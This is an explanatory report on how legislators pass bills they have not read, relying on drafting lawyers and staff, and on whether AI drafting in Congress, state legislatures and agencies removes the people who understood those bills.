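# Does AI drafting remove the people who made unread legislation tolerable?

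## How legislatures pass bills their members have not read

A bill is the text of a proposed law, the exact words that courts and government agencies must apply if it passes. In the US Congress and many other legislatures, members routinely debate, amend and pass unread legislation, meaning bills that most of the members voting have not read.

Legislators leave bills unread partly because there is so much text. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term, and a single major bill can run past a thousand pages. Much of the text also consists of instructions for changing older laws (strike this phrase, insert that one), so a reader who wants to know the effect has to keep the older law open alongside. Even then, a layperson may not understand it. The political scientist James Curry, who has studied how information moves through the House of Representatives, thinks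 the popular demand that members "read the bill" misses this problem. He writes in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* that most ordinary members lack the technical and policy knowledge to see what a proposal would do, even when they read it.

So legislators rely on intermediaries who know what is in the text. Personal aides work for one member. Committee staff are policy specialists who work for a committee's majority or minority and negotiate the content of bills. Legislative counsel are nonpartisan lawyers whom the legislature employs to write bills and amendments for its members. Research and budget staff supply legal analysis and cost estimates.

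Congress built up this workforce over the twentieth century, largely to avoid depending on outside expertise. *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (Cross and Gluck) traces the drafting offices to Middleton Beaman, a law professor whom Columbia University sent to Washington in 1916 to help committees write statutes. The Revenue Act of 1918 made that service a permanent office with a branch for each chamber. The offices stayed small, and for decades lawyers in the executive agencies did much of the drafting. In 1970 Congress passed a reorganization act that expanded the House drafting office and created the Congressional Research Service, its in-house research arm. *Evolution of Legislative Drafting* (Shobe 2014) treats that act as the start of modern drafting in Congress. Shobe, a former House drafter, lists four groups that contribute to a typical statute: legislative counsel, the Congressional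 Research Service, committee staff and outside lobbyists.

### One bill, from idea to vote

The National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set military policy, shows the scale of the problem. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* gave Congress the figures for the 2025 bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved a 1,008-page version by 57 votes to 1. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments with the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate. The House agreed to 338 of them and passed a version of 1,484 pages, nearly 50% longer than the committee's.

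A provision in a bill like this may start with a member, a committee, an agency or a lobbyist. Someone on the staff then has to turn the idea into a drafting request. In a member's own office, a personal aide does this. The second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Bressman and Gluck, 2014), a large survey of congressional drafters, describes such aides as often young and without legal training. The aide does not usually write the legal text. Cross and Gluck found that policy staff, including senior staff, tend to send legislative counsel an outline, often in bullet points. Sometimes a lobbyist's draft serves as the starting point.

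Legislative counsel turn the outline into statutory language. The House office had 73 attorneys in April 2025, according to Burke, and in the previous two-year Congress they prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. (Members introduced only about a third of those bills.) The attorneys specialize by area of law and may revise the wording with the aide until it fits the policy. Burke describes drafting sessions as the main way his office teaches staff to read legislation and explain it to members. At this step, one person has normally read every word of the bill and written most of them. But the office recently opened a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review, so a bill can already come out in official form without a lawyer there having checked it.

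Committee staff assemble the bill and settle its contents in negotiations with the other party's staff. Members then debate and amend the text in a committee session called the markup. This is where members work most closely with the bill's details, and they do so with staff beside them. When the committee sends the bill to the full chamber, it usually includes a committee report in which staff explain the bill in plainer English.

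Other offices review the bill for particular purposes. Analysts at the Congressional Budget Office estimate what it will cost, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate its effect on tax revenue. The parliamentarians, who advise each chamber on procedure, decide from its subject which committee should have it. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes the summaries that appear on Congress's public website. None of these people needs to master the whole text. But their conclusions reach more people than the text does, and Cross and Gluck argue that a cost estimate can matter more to members' understanding of a bill than its wording.

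Party leaders decide when the bill comes to the floor and, through the Rules Committee, which amendments get a vote. Their control has increased. One staffer told Cross and Gluck that the House and Senate used to spend two weeks amending the defense bill on the floor and now spend one day. The two chambers once sent differing versions of a bill to a joint conference, where members and staff reconciled them in a last round of drafting. Conferences have largely disappeared because a changed text needs a new vote in both chambers. Staff and leaders now settle the differences earlier and in private, a process insiders call "preconference."

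Members come to a bill last, and by the time they vote they have typically had a recommendation from an aide, a summary from the party and some idea of how colleagues on the committee are voting. After the bill becomes law, lawyers in another nonpartisan office, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, still move provisions and adjust cross-references as they sort it into the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes.

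### What the drafters said

The best evidence on who writes and who reads bills comes from the survey already mentioned. Its first part, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013), describes the method. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, the two law professors asked 137 congressional staff with drafting responsibility the same 171 questions aloud. The respondents came from 26 committees and the two drafting offices, and made up about a fifth of the roughly 650 counsels who then worked there. Fifty-four worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans, and 31 were nonpartisan, most of them legislative counsel.

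Gluck and Bressman mainly asked whether drafters had heard of the rules judges use to interpret statutes. Much of what they learned about who reads bills came from the more than 4,000 comments that respondents added to their answers. Respondents volunteered more than sixty times that legislative counsel write much of the actual text. Members contributed in general terms and rarely dealt with wording. One respondent said that most committee staff do not read the text either, and that everyone else works from section-by-section summaries: "The very best members don't even read the text, they all just read summaries."

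Members of some committees vote on a summary of a bill instead of its text. Eight respondents said so, and Gluck and Bressman confirmed it with staff of the committees concerned. These committees, including Senate Finance and House Budget, voted on a "conceptual" document that described in lay terms what the statute was meant to do, and sent the bill to the full chamber on that basis. Members outside a committee often defer to its vote, so a bill can pass because committee members approved a summary of it.

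The respondents did not regard any of this as a loss of control. More than 100 of them thought a committee report or similar document was equally reliable whether a member or a staffer had drafted it. They pointed out that staff who cross their bosses lose their jobs. But that threat affects some staff more than others. Committee staff, who write the explanations, know the subject and answer to elected members. Legislative counsel know how to write a statute and produce much of the text, but they serve the whole chamber and do not answer directly to the members whose bills they write. The full understanding of a bill may therefore be spread across two or three people who talk to each other.

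These findings call for some caution. The respondents were volunteers, and Gluck and Bressman acknowledge that people with an interest in drafting may have been more willing to take part. Committee staff also have some motive to stress the importance of documents they write. The sample included no members, and the bluntest remarks about members not reading bills came from individual respondents and were not tallied. The evidence on the division of labor is firmer, because Cross and Gluck interviewed another twenty partisan staffers between 2017 and 2019 and heard the same account of who writes the text.

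### Voting by cues

Members who have not read a bill still have to vote yes or no on it, and they vote often. In 1997 and 1998, the House held 1,187 recorded votes and the Senate held 633 (cited in Box-Steffensmeier et al., 2015). On big, divisive questions, members can usually follow the party line. Most votes concern less conspicuous matters, and for these, members take cues by looking at how a better-informed person is voting and voting the same way.

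The classic account is *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, for which the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed House members in 1969 about how they had decided particular votes. It describes a routine that a busy member can repeat for each vote. The member first asks whether the bill is controversial. If it isn't, he votes with the majority. If it is, he considers only the people who matter to him, such as constituents, trusted colleagues, party leaders, interest groups or the administration. If those people agree, he votes as they would wish. Only if they disagree does he need to think much harder, and even then he weighs their positions more than the bill's text.

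It is difficult to prove that members follow cues, since legislators who are close to one another tend to agree anyway. Christian Fong of the University of Michigan got around this by studying legislators who moved to a new committee in the middle of a term, as he discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He found that after the move, the colleagues with whom they usually cosponsored bills began voting with them more often on the new committee's subjects. Because the friendships predated the new access to expertise, this is fairly good evidence that members look for a colleague who knows the subject, and notice when someone new gains that knowledge.

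A cue is less reliable when the person giving it wants something. Curry's dissertation, *Information Control* (2011), drew on thirty interviews with members and staff and a set of important House bills from 2001 to 2008 to argue that leaders use members' dependence on them to pass bills. They withhold the text, call votes at short notice and pack many subjects into one large bill. They do this most for their own priorities and where outside groups might otherwise interfere. The book that grew out of the dissertation, *Legislating in the Dark*, describes leaders who can emphasize or obscure particular items because the rank and file learn about the bill from them.

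His leading example is the economic stimulus of February 2009. Negotiators filed the final text, 1,100 pages and about 175,000 words, at around 10:30 in the evening. Debate began thirteen hours later, and by three that afternoon the House had passed the bill with the votes of all but eight of the majority Democrats. The text would have taken fourteen and a half hours of continuous reading at an ordinary speed. John Boehner, the Republican leader, complained on the floor that not one member had read it, though he allowed that some staffer on the Appropriations Committee might have.

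Most political scientists had seen congressional leaders as agents whom ordinary members closely control. If Curry is right, that control is hard to exercise, because a member who knows a bill only through the leader's account will struggle to tell when that account is slanted. The members Fong describes rely on others in much the same way, though, and how well this serves members depends on whom they rely on and what that person wants.

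### Elsewhere

In most parliamentary systems, the government drafts the majority of bills. In Britain, specialist government lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel write them for ministers. Backbenchers get a finished text they had little part in writing, and most vote as their party asks. But they know whom to question, because a minister has to defend the bill in Parliament.

Some American state legislatures are at the other extreme, with few staff to help members understand bills. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, and an ordinary representative has no personal staff. A central office drafts the bills, and a member who wants to know what a bill would do asks a colleague on the committee or a lobbyist. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) notes that state legislators face thousands of proposals a session under severe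 time pressure, and reports that changing one legislator's mind could lead others to follow. Where staff are scarce, members may rely mostly on a single informed colleague to learn what a bill would do.

### The claim about AI

Even in his complaint, Boehner allowed that one staffer might have read the stimulus bill overnight. The usual defense of unread legislation depends heavily on such a person. It holds that a member doesn't need to read a bill if someone else has understood it, works for the member or the chamber, and stands to suffer for getting it wrong.

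AI drafting, which means using a language model to write some or all of a bill, amendment or regulation, might remove the person who understands a bill that members have not read. Suppose an aide gives a model the bullet points that would once have gone to legislative counsel. Committee staff, short of time, ask a model to check the result, and a model also writes the summary that the member carries to the floor. All the usual steps have taken place, but the bill could come to a vote without any person having understood it. This report examines the claim that unread bills were tolerable because some people had understood them, and that AI drafting removes those people.

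Those people contributed at least four things, and AI may not affect all four in the same way. First, they know how law works, including how new wording will interact with an old statute or how an agency will interpret a vague verb. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts use it but have not written it down and may be unable to state it in full. Second, they correct errors. A drafter notices that a cross-reference leads to the wrong section, or a committee staffer finds a clause that nobody agreed to. Third, if they dislike what is going into a bill, they can warn the member, the other party, or a reporter. Finally, they are answerable for the text, which means they can be identified, questioned about it, and held to account for it.

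People who accept this still disagree about what AI changes. Some think it only widens an old gap in legislative review. Members were already voting on the word of others, some of them lobbyists or leaders with an interest in the outcome, and a model is one more source of drafts and summaries to be used with care. Others think the change is one of kind, because a member who depends on people can call one of them and ask why section 12 is there. Without those people, they argue, the vote would become nominal oversight, meaning approval by someone who has the formal power to refuse but lacks the knowledge or means to use it.

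How accurately models draft today matters to this dispute, but what a legislature would lose if every draft were flawless is a separate question. Even with no errors to catch, a member might want to know who had decided what went into the text.

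## Where AI now enters drafting and whose work it replaces

The first American politicians to write legislation with a language model wanted people to know about it. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, used ChatGPT to generate a resolution in support of Congress focusing on AI. He called it the first federal legislation written by AI, as the journalist Katie McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* By 2026 congressional staff were routinely using chatbots, mostly without announcing it.

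How AI drafting affects the people who understand a bill depends on who would otherwise have done the work. Some AI drafts go to expert lawyers, who have to repair them. In other cases, an aide uses a model for some of the reading and writing they would otherwise do themselves. Many state legislators who draft with AI never had an aide or an expert to replace.

### More work for the House's lawyers

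In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that AI-written bills were straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who work or have worked with the office. The Next Web's detailed summary of the report, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, attributes the central claim to one unnamed person who had advised the office on technology. This person said that the lawyers spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would need to write the bill from scratch. No published timings support this impression, but the errors that others described make it plausible.

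Most of these errors are small. A model may cite the wrong section of an older statute. It may define "state" as the fifty states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal program. Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss nuances such as whether to deliver money through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice can affect who benefits. A deduction is usually worth more to someone in a higher tax bracket, while a grant can reach someone who owes no tax.

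Better models may well stop getting citations wrong. Ballou's example is harder to fix, because choosing between a credit and a grant is a policy decision. If the aide never made that decision, the model has to pick one or prompt the aide to choose. A lawyer who receives the finished draft can't tell from the text whether anyone chose the credit on purpose, and has to ask the aide. That conversation normally happens before drafting, and having it afterward means the lawyer also has to take apart a text that looks complete.

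TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he wrote statutory language. Congress began to abandon this practice long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House's tax-writing committee started requiring actual legislative language before its markups, and more proposals came from outside groups. The post suggests that AI may be the endpoint of this loss of skill, since a prompt can turn a policy idea into a bill without expert discussion. It also allows that staff might recover some of Hussey's method if they used a model repeatedly while working out the policy, instead of once to produce the text.

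The claim that AI has flooded the office with requests is weaker. The 72% rise cited by Politico comes from April 2025 testimony by Burke, the head of the office. It covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, compared with the same period two years earlier. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* repeated it as a rise for 2025, without mentioning the 60-day limit. The Next Web reports that Burke gave appropriators a count covering a longer period in March 2026. Subtracting the early figures from the later ones shows what happened to requests after the first two months, if the office counted them the same way both times.

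| Requests to the House office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |

After the early rush, the office received fewer requests than in the same part of the previous Congress. Members' offices may have sent their requests sooner. The office had also grown to 78 attorneys in the first session of the new Congress, ten more than in the last session of the old one, so the average attorney probably received no more requests than before.

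The longer trend also began before AI could have caused it. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress of 2015 and 2016, and 9,709 in the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which ended about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Burke has given another reason for the workload, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited how much judges defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The decision puts pressure on Congress to settle more of the details itself. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) quotes Burke telling appropriators that the office has more work to the extent that bills now need greater detail.

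None of this refutes the lawyers' complaint, which is about hours. An office can receive the same number of requests and still fall behind if each one takes longer, and the published figures don't include the time spent per request. In his 2026 testimony, Burke only forecast an increase, writing that his office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it. Lobbyists' drafts caused this problem before AI did, but anyone can now produce such a draft with a chatbot in a few minutes. One of Politico's anonymous staffers put much of the blame on people and organizations outside Congress who use chatbots this way.

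The House lawyers have less access to these tools than the people whose drafts they correct. Charlotte Lee, a technologist who helped design software for the office, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while legislative counsel cannot use the commercial products. Burke testified that a group of his staff was evaluating one, Microsoft's Copilot, for tasks such as legal research. The office does have a program called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change the existing US Code and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. The Senate has been piloting it too, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap March 20 2026* (2026). The recap also describes two ideas from a House study of drafting, a portal where members' offices could track their requests to legislative counsel and a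 simple editor in which aides could change the non-legal parts of a draft. These official tools leave the legal wording to the lawyers, whereas an aide with a chatbot can write it before any lawyer is involved.

In the House, AI has not removed the drafting lawyers, but it may be taking up their time. Burke said in 2025 that excessive workload already limited the drafting sessions in which aides learn to read legislation. Lawyers who spend time repairing AI drafts have less time for those sessions.

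An aide can also avoid the lawyers' review by choosing the office's "formatting only" track. Aides who did this used to need a lawyer or lobbyist to write something that looked like a bill, but now they can use a chatbot. If many aides did this, the lawyers would have less work and more bills would go unreviewed, so a lighter workload wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

### Work that aides used to do

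The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers in 2026 about how they use AI. The resulting article, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, describes aides using chatbots for speeches, news releases, constituent mail, hearing questions and amendments. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half are now in use. License use is a poor measure of AI drafting because aides can also use Copilot for other tasks, such as editing spreadsheets.

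Much of what the Post found is ordinary office work, where a model's mistake would not change any statute. A press secretary asked Claude for the names of reporters in an unfamiliar town, and another aide uses it to run his office's communications budget.

Some examples are closer to lawmaking. One Republican subcommittee aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. The subcommittee has also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions for them. A Senate committee staffer told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to get through 40- or 50-page agency reports.

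Committee staff matter more here than personal aides because a member who follows a colleague on the committee is often relying indirectly on the committee's staff. A specialist who asks a model to summarize a report on telecommunications can usually tell when the summary sounds wrong. Someone new to the subject may miss the error and pass the summary on with the committee's authority. But the interviews are a few staffers' descriptions of their own habits, and they show only that committee offices use AI, not that anyone there has stopped understanding the bills. An amendment to a spending bill may also only change a dollar figure or forbid spending on some purpose, which an aide can check in a minute.

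The Republican Study Committee, a large caucus of House conservatives, has gone further and built a tool for one specialized kind of drafting. In January 2026 it published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, together with what House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington called the "Byrd Bot." Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance, but a budget procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass a bill. The Byrd Rule, which gives the tool its name, requires every provision in such a bill to affect the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify, and in 2025 Republicans had to drop several priorities from a major tax and spending law because the parliamentarian found them ineligible.

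According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), Byrd Bot sifts through documents and generates text meant to comply with the Byrd rule. In its own summary, the caucus promised that the tool would "generate compliant legislative text and preempt Democrat challenges." Arrington said that if the tool could identify likely objections, Republicans could prepare wording more likely to survive them.

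This is work for staff who know how the parliamentarian has ruled before and can guess how the next ruling will go. Few people have that judgment, and a caucus that could get it from software would depend less on the committees and lawyers who have it now. The parliamentarian would still review the output as an independent expert, but only to decide whether each provision belongs in a budget bill. A provision can pass that test without any member understanding what else it does.

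No public evidence shows how well the Byrd Bot works. When the caucus announced it, many congressional Republicans doubted they could pass a second reconciliation bill.

### Legislatures with few experts to replace

State legislators often turn to AI because they have nobody else to ask. "You have a lot of workload and no staff to help you out," Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, told The Economist (2026). In a National Conference of State Legislatures survey reported by the magazine, 44% of state legislative staff said they used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. But the survey covered only staff, so it leaves out legislators who have none, and using AI at work can mean anything from drafting a bill to transcribing a hearing.

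Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including research, speeches and writing legislation. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told McQue that legislators there have neither offices nor paid staff. She uses models to summarize long bills for colleagues whose support she wants and to suggest revisions to draft language.

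Priestley also described how one bill came about. She asked a model how other states protect the data they hold, and it pointed her to a California law. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved in that law, and later introduced a Vermont bill based on it. In this case AI led a legislator without staff to people who knew the subject. She says she never relies on the tools completely and always shows the result to another person, but she doesn't know how many of her colleagues do the same.

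For a legislator in this position, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a colleague, a lobbyist or no help at all. If the model replaces a lobbyist's explanation, the member may be better informed, or at least less dependent on someone who wants a particular vote. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be an improvement on some of them. He added that senior staff and then members normally vet these first drafts, a protection that a member without staff lacks.

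A state's central drafting office can fill some of that gap if the text goes through it. Priestley said that policy staff in Vermont worry about lobbyists who write amendments with AI and hand them directly to a committee. "LLMs enable people to think they have a lawyer in their pocket," she said. If a committee chair accepted such language without sending it to legislative counsel, it could become law before any lawyer had reviewed it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

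Congress is better staffed than any of these legislatures, but it has fewer experts than it once did. In written testimony to the House, Noveck (2025) put committee staff at roughly 40% below their 1980 level and said that expertise in Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Some of the expertise that AI might replace was therefore lost decades before AI could draft legislation. These losses support the view that AI widens an old gap, and they leave fewer people to notice a bad draft.

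In the best-documented case of a legislature adopting an AI-written text, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance in October 2023 proposed by one of its members, Ramiro Rosário. In late November, after it had taken effect, he revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić 2026) recounts that he entered a 49-word prompt and within seconds received a complete proposal, including its justifications. He had kept ChatGPT's role from his colleagues because he thought they would never put the proposal to a vote if they knew.

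In the same year, by contrast, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models and disclosed this in the bill itself. A legislative committee held a hearing on the bill and later incorporated it into a new one.

The Porto Alegre case shows that a legislature can unknowingly adopt a measure written entirely by AI. It's less clear that the council lost anyone who would have understood the measure. Rosário could read the text before he proposed it, and the other members could read it too and question him about it, as they could with a proposal written by an aide. But because he withheld the text's origin, they could not consider it when deciding how closely to check the text.

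### Plans to make AI the main drafter

In all these cases, somebody chose to use a chatbot for a particular task. Some governments want to build AI into the drafting process itself, so that a model writes the first draft and staff mostly check it instead of writing it themselves, as they used to.

The Trump administration is planning to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transportation regulations, according to McQue. An agency writes regulations under powers that a statute has already given it, and Congress does not ordinarily vote on them. If nobody at the Transportation Department fully understood a rule that Gemini had written, the department's officials, rather than legislators, would be approving text they did not fully understand. Legislators would still be affected, because they often write statutes in general terms and count on an agency's specialists to work out the rest.

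Federal agencies must consider public comments on their proposed rules, which gives people a chance to object. But Calo worries that people will flood agencies with AI-written comments too, until officials can no longer find the real ones and stop paying attention. In the worst case, AI models would write both the rule and most of the comments on it.

State governments have started by using AI to review existing rules. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies to scan their regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them, aiming to cut regulation by a third. Vulcan also offers to draft statutes and regulations with supporting citations. It is hard to tell how many governments use such products for drafting. For example, McQue names the US Department of Education among Vulcan's users, but the company's chief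 executive denied this in a comment under the article.

The United Arab Emirates announced a broader program in April 2025, in which AI would help write and amend laws. Its national assembly only advises on legislation, so the program mainly tests how a government drafts and can show little about whether elected members understand the laws they pass.

In each of these plans, the number of people who can check the text matters more than the speed of the model. TaxProf Blog points out that AI can produce alarming volumes of text while the capacity of human experts stays roughly fixed. A department that drafts ten times as many rules with the same staff has a tenth of the time to check each one, even if every draft is better than a person would have written.

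### What has reached a vote in Congress

As of August 2026, neither chamber of Congress was known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI. The drafts Politico reported on had reached the House lawyers' office, where someone could still correct or reject them.

The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring. One staffer told Politico that AI users in Congress mostly keep quiet because the practice still feels taboo. Congress's most public example came to light in June 2026 only because someone in Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had pasted a chatbot's timestamp into an amendment summary.

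A bill written entirely by AI is also unlikely in Congress, where many people contribute to any large bill. If aides had used a chatbot to write fifty of the 338 amendments to the 2025 defense bill and sent them through without legal review, the bill as a whole would still have counted as human work.

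## What drafters know when they turn a policy into law

A drafting lawyer knows how to word a statute, but much of the job is finding out what it is supposed to do. Clients usually arrive with an aim and a few decisions, and often don't know which others they still need to make. In *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel asks for careful analysis of the legal problems as well as accurate wording. It also expects drafters to fit each new measure to earlier laws, so that the measure works "without producing unintended consequences."

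In rough order, the drafter hears the client's aim, asks about whatever the client has not decided, picks a legal instrument, fits it into existing statutes and tells the client the consequences. Those consequences often change the client's mind about the aim, and then they start again.

### Giving every household $1,000

Suppose a member of Congress wants to give every household $1,000 to help with heating bills, and an aide passes that one-sentence request to a drafter. The drafter first needs to know why, because helping people who can't afford to heat their homes requires a different law from softening a price rise for everybody.

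The sentence also leaves questions open. Do two friends who share an apartment count as one household or two? Does the money come once or every winter? What about tenants whose rent includes heating? Even a rule that looks clear can raise dozens of these questions. Manfred Kohler, who spent most of his career at the European Commission working on product laws, examined a one-sentence EU rule that businesses may sell only safe products. Writing in *The Loophole* (2025), the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal for drafters, he filled more than a page with questions the rule doesn't answer, including whether a laser hair-removal device has to be safe for a child who plays with it as a toy gun.

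Whether drafters write a benefit as a deduction, a credit or a grant determines who gets the money. A household with $3,000 of taxable income and a tax rate of 10% owes $300. A $1,000 deduction lowers its taxable income to $2,000 and its tax to $200, so the household gains $100. A $1,000 nonrefundable credit reduces the tax itself, but not below zero, so the household gains $300. If the credit is refundable, the government also pays the household the remaining $700. A grant provides the full $1,000 outside the tax system, if Congress funds it.

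| Instrument | No taxable income | $3,000 taxable income, 10% rate | High income, 37% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 deduction | $0 | $100 | $370 |
| $1,000 nonrefundable credit | $0 | $300 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 refundable credit | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 grant, if funded | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A deduction saves the household at the 37% rate $370, almost four times what the poorer household saves. A larger deduction would not solve this, because even one that eliminated all $3,000 of the poorer household's taxable income would save it only the $300 it owes.

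If the member chooses a credit, the drafter has to decide where to put it in the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. The Code keeps nonrefundable personal credits in one group of sections and refundable credits in another. A sentence that allows a $1,000 credit against a person's tax can read the same in either place, but a separate section caps the total of the nonrefundable credits at the tax the person owes. The household in the example could therefore get $300 or $1,000 depending on where the bill inserts the new section, and someone who reads only the bill may not notice.

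The drafter then explains the consequences of each option. A refundable credit reaches only people who file a tax return, and it may arrive months after the heating bill. A grant needs an agency to run it, and it might count as income when a family applies for other benefits unless the law says otherwise. After hearing this, the member may decide that the money should go to fewer people or should not go through the tax system.

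Suppose the aide gives the same sentence to a chatbot and gets back a nonrefundable credit. Even if the draft is flawless legal writing, with correct citations and wording that matches the rest of the Code, the poorer household will still get $300. A lawyer who checks that draft for errors will find none, because the problem is that nobody knew they were choosing between a refundable and a nonrefundable credit.

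Definitions can hide choices in the same way. If the member prefers that state governments hand out the grants, the drafter has to ask what "state" means. Splitting $500 million equally among the 50 states gives each $10 million. Including Washington DC and the five inhabited territories reduces each share to about $8.9 million. The more than 570 federally recognized tribal nations would probably need their own formula. Defining "state" as "the 50 States" excludes all of these other governments, though it doesn't look like a decision about money.

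Human drafters also choose words that can be read in ways that defeat the policy. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits to people who bought health insurance through a marketplace "established by the State." Opponents argued that this left out everyone in states where the federal government ran the marketplace. Those people kept their credits only because the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2015.

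### Ward Hussey's drafting room

For about four decades, the House had a method for making these choices explicit before anyone wrote tax legislation. Oei and Osofsky (2019), in *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, reconstructed it from interviews with 26 government lawyers who had worked on tax bills. Those who served in the 1980s repeatedly mentioned Ward Hussey, who joined the House office in 1946 and retired in 1989. One rumor held that he had written 90% of the Code.

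Members of the tax-writing committee first agreed on a policy in plain terms, with no statutory text in front of them. Staff then met in the drafting room, where Hussey questioned them about how to carry out what the members had agreed, why they preferred one rule to another and what problems it would cause. He relied mainly on the nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation for answers. He and his deputy, John Buckley, wrote the text only after this questioning. The others could point out problems with it, but he did not welcome alternative wording, and one interviewee recalled him throwing people out of the room.

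The law professor Daniel Shaviro sat at that table as a young Joint Committee attorney during the tax reform of 1986. In *sad news*, a blog post written after Hussey's death, Shaviro (2009) remembers him listening for a while, then starting to draft in chalk on a large green board. According to Shaviro, Hussey's main task was to make the law work even when clever tax lawyers tried to misread it for their clients.

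The questions could also change the policy. The economist Pete Davis described his first session, in 1974, in a comment that Shaviro posted for him. Davis was 24 and ran the Joint Committee's computer model of the income tax. He sat silent for two hours and then asked whether anyone knew what the idea under discussion would cost. He guessed several hundred million dollars. The room went quiet, the group made some adjustments, and Hussey told him to come back anytime.

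Another commenter remembered someone handing Hussey a provision already in legal form. Hussey praised it, dropped it in the wastebasket and began again. Starting over made the sponsors explain the policy, which a finished draft lets them skip, though Hussey may also have acted partly out of vanity.

Hussey's office also filled gaps in the policies that members wanted. When Congress created a tax credit for rehabilitating buildings, somebody had to say how much of a building must survive for the work to count as rehabilitation. Hussey or Buckley came up with a rule that three of the existing outer walls had to stay. Shaviro doubted that this made much sense as policy, but it gave officials something they could apply. A chatbot might also fill such a gap with a rule of its own. The difference was that the staff who had worked on the policy were there with the drafters and could ask why the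 rule required three walls and not two.

These are memories of Hussey, whom many of the speakers admired, and they don't all agree. One interviewee said the usual process broke down at the end of a session, when members' staff wrote pieces of a huge bill and legislative counsel gave them only a "cursory look." Hussey's method probably worked best when there was time for it.

It weakened after the House tax committee, under its chairman Bill Archer, switched to statutory text for markups. Members now had the actual words in front of them, but Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said that they still paid little attention to the wording. Staff had to settle more of the wording before members had given them any guidance, and the extra work led them to seek more drafting help from lobbyists. The tax agency's lawyers once commented on drafts routinely, but their division no longer exists. One interviewee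 thought that nobody was clearly in control any more, and that whoever had the strongest personality in the room had an outsize say.

Despite the decline, congressional drafters had become more professional over time and may now pay more attention to how courts will read their work, according to research by Shobe that Oei and Osofsky cite.

Outside tax law, Hussey's kind of control may never have been normal. Nourse and Schacter (2002), in *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, interviewed people who wrote bills for the Senate Judiciary Committee. They found that the process varied a great deal from bill to bill and that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters all wrote text. The committee's staff could choose whether to involve legislative counsel. The drafters generally knew the rules judges use to interpret statutes but did not apply them systematically.

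Nourse and Schacter attribute this to a difference in what judges and legislators value. Judges prize clear text, an "interpretive" virtue, while legislators care more about "constitutive" virtues, meaning acting and reaching agreement. A phrase may be vague because two senators would not have agreed to a clearer one. A drafter who insisted on settling every question might produce a better statute that no longer had the votes. So an expert needs to tell an accidental gap from one the deal depends on, and the text alone may not show which it is.

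### Tacit knowledge and unpublished knowledge

People who doubt that AI can draft laws often appeal to tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't say how. A witness can build a likeness from police pictures of noses and mouths but still can't explain how they match a picture to the face they remember. On Polanyi's account, a fact that someone could state but hasn't published is not tacit.

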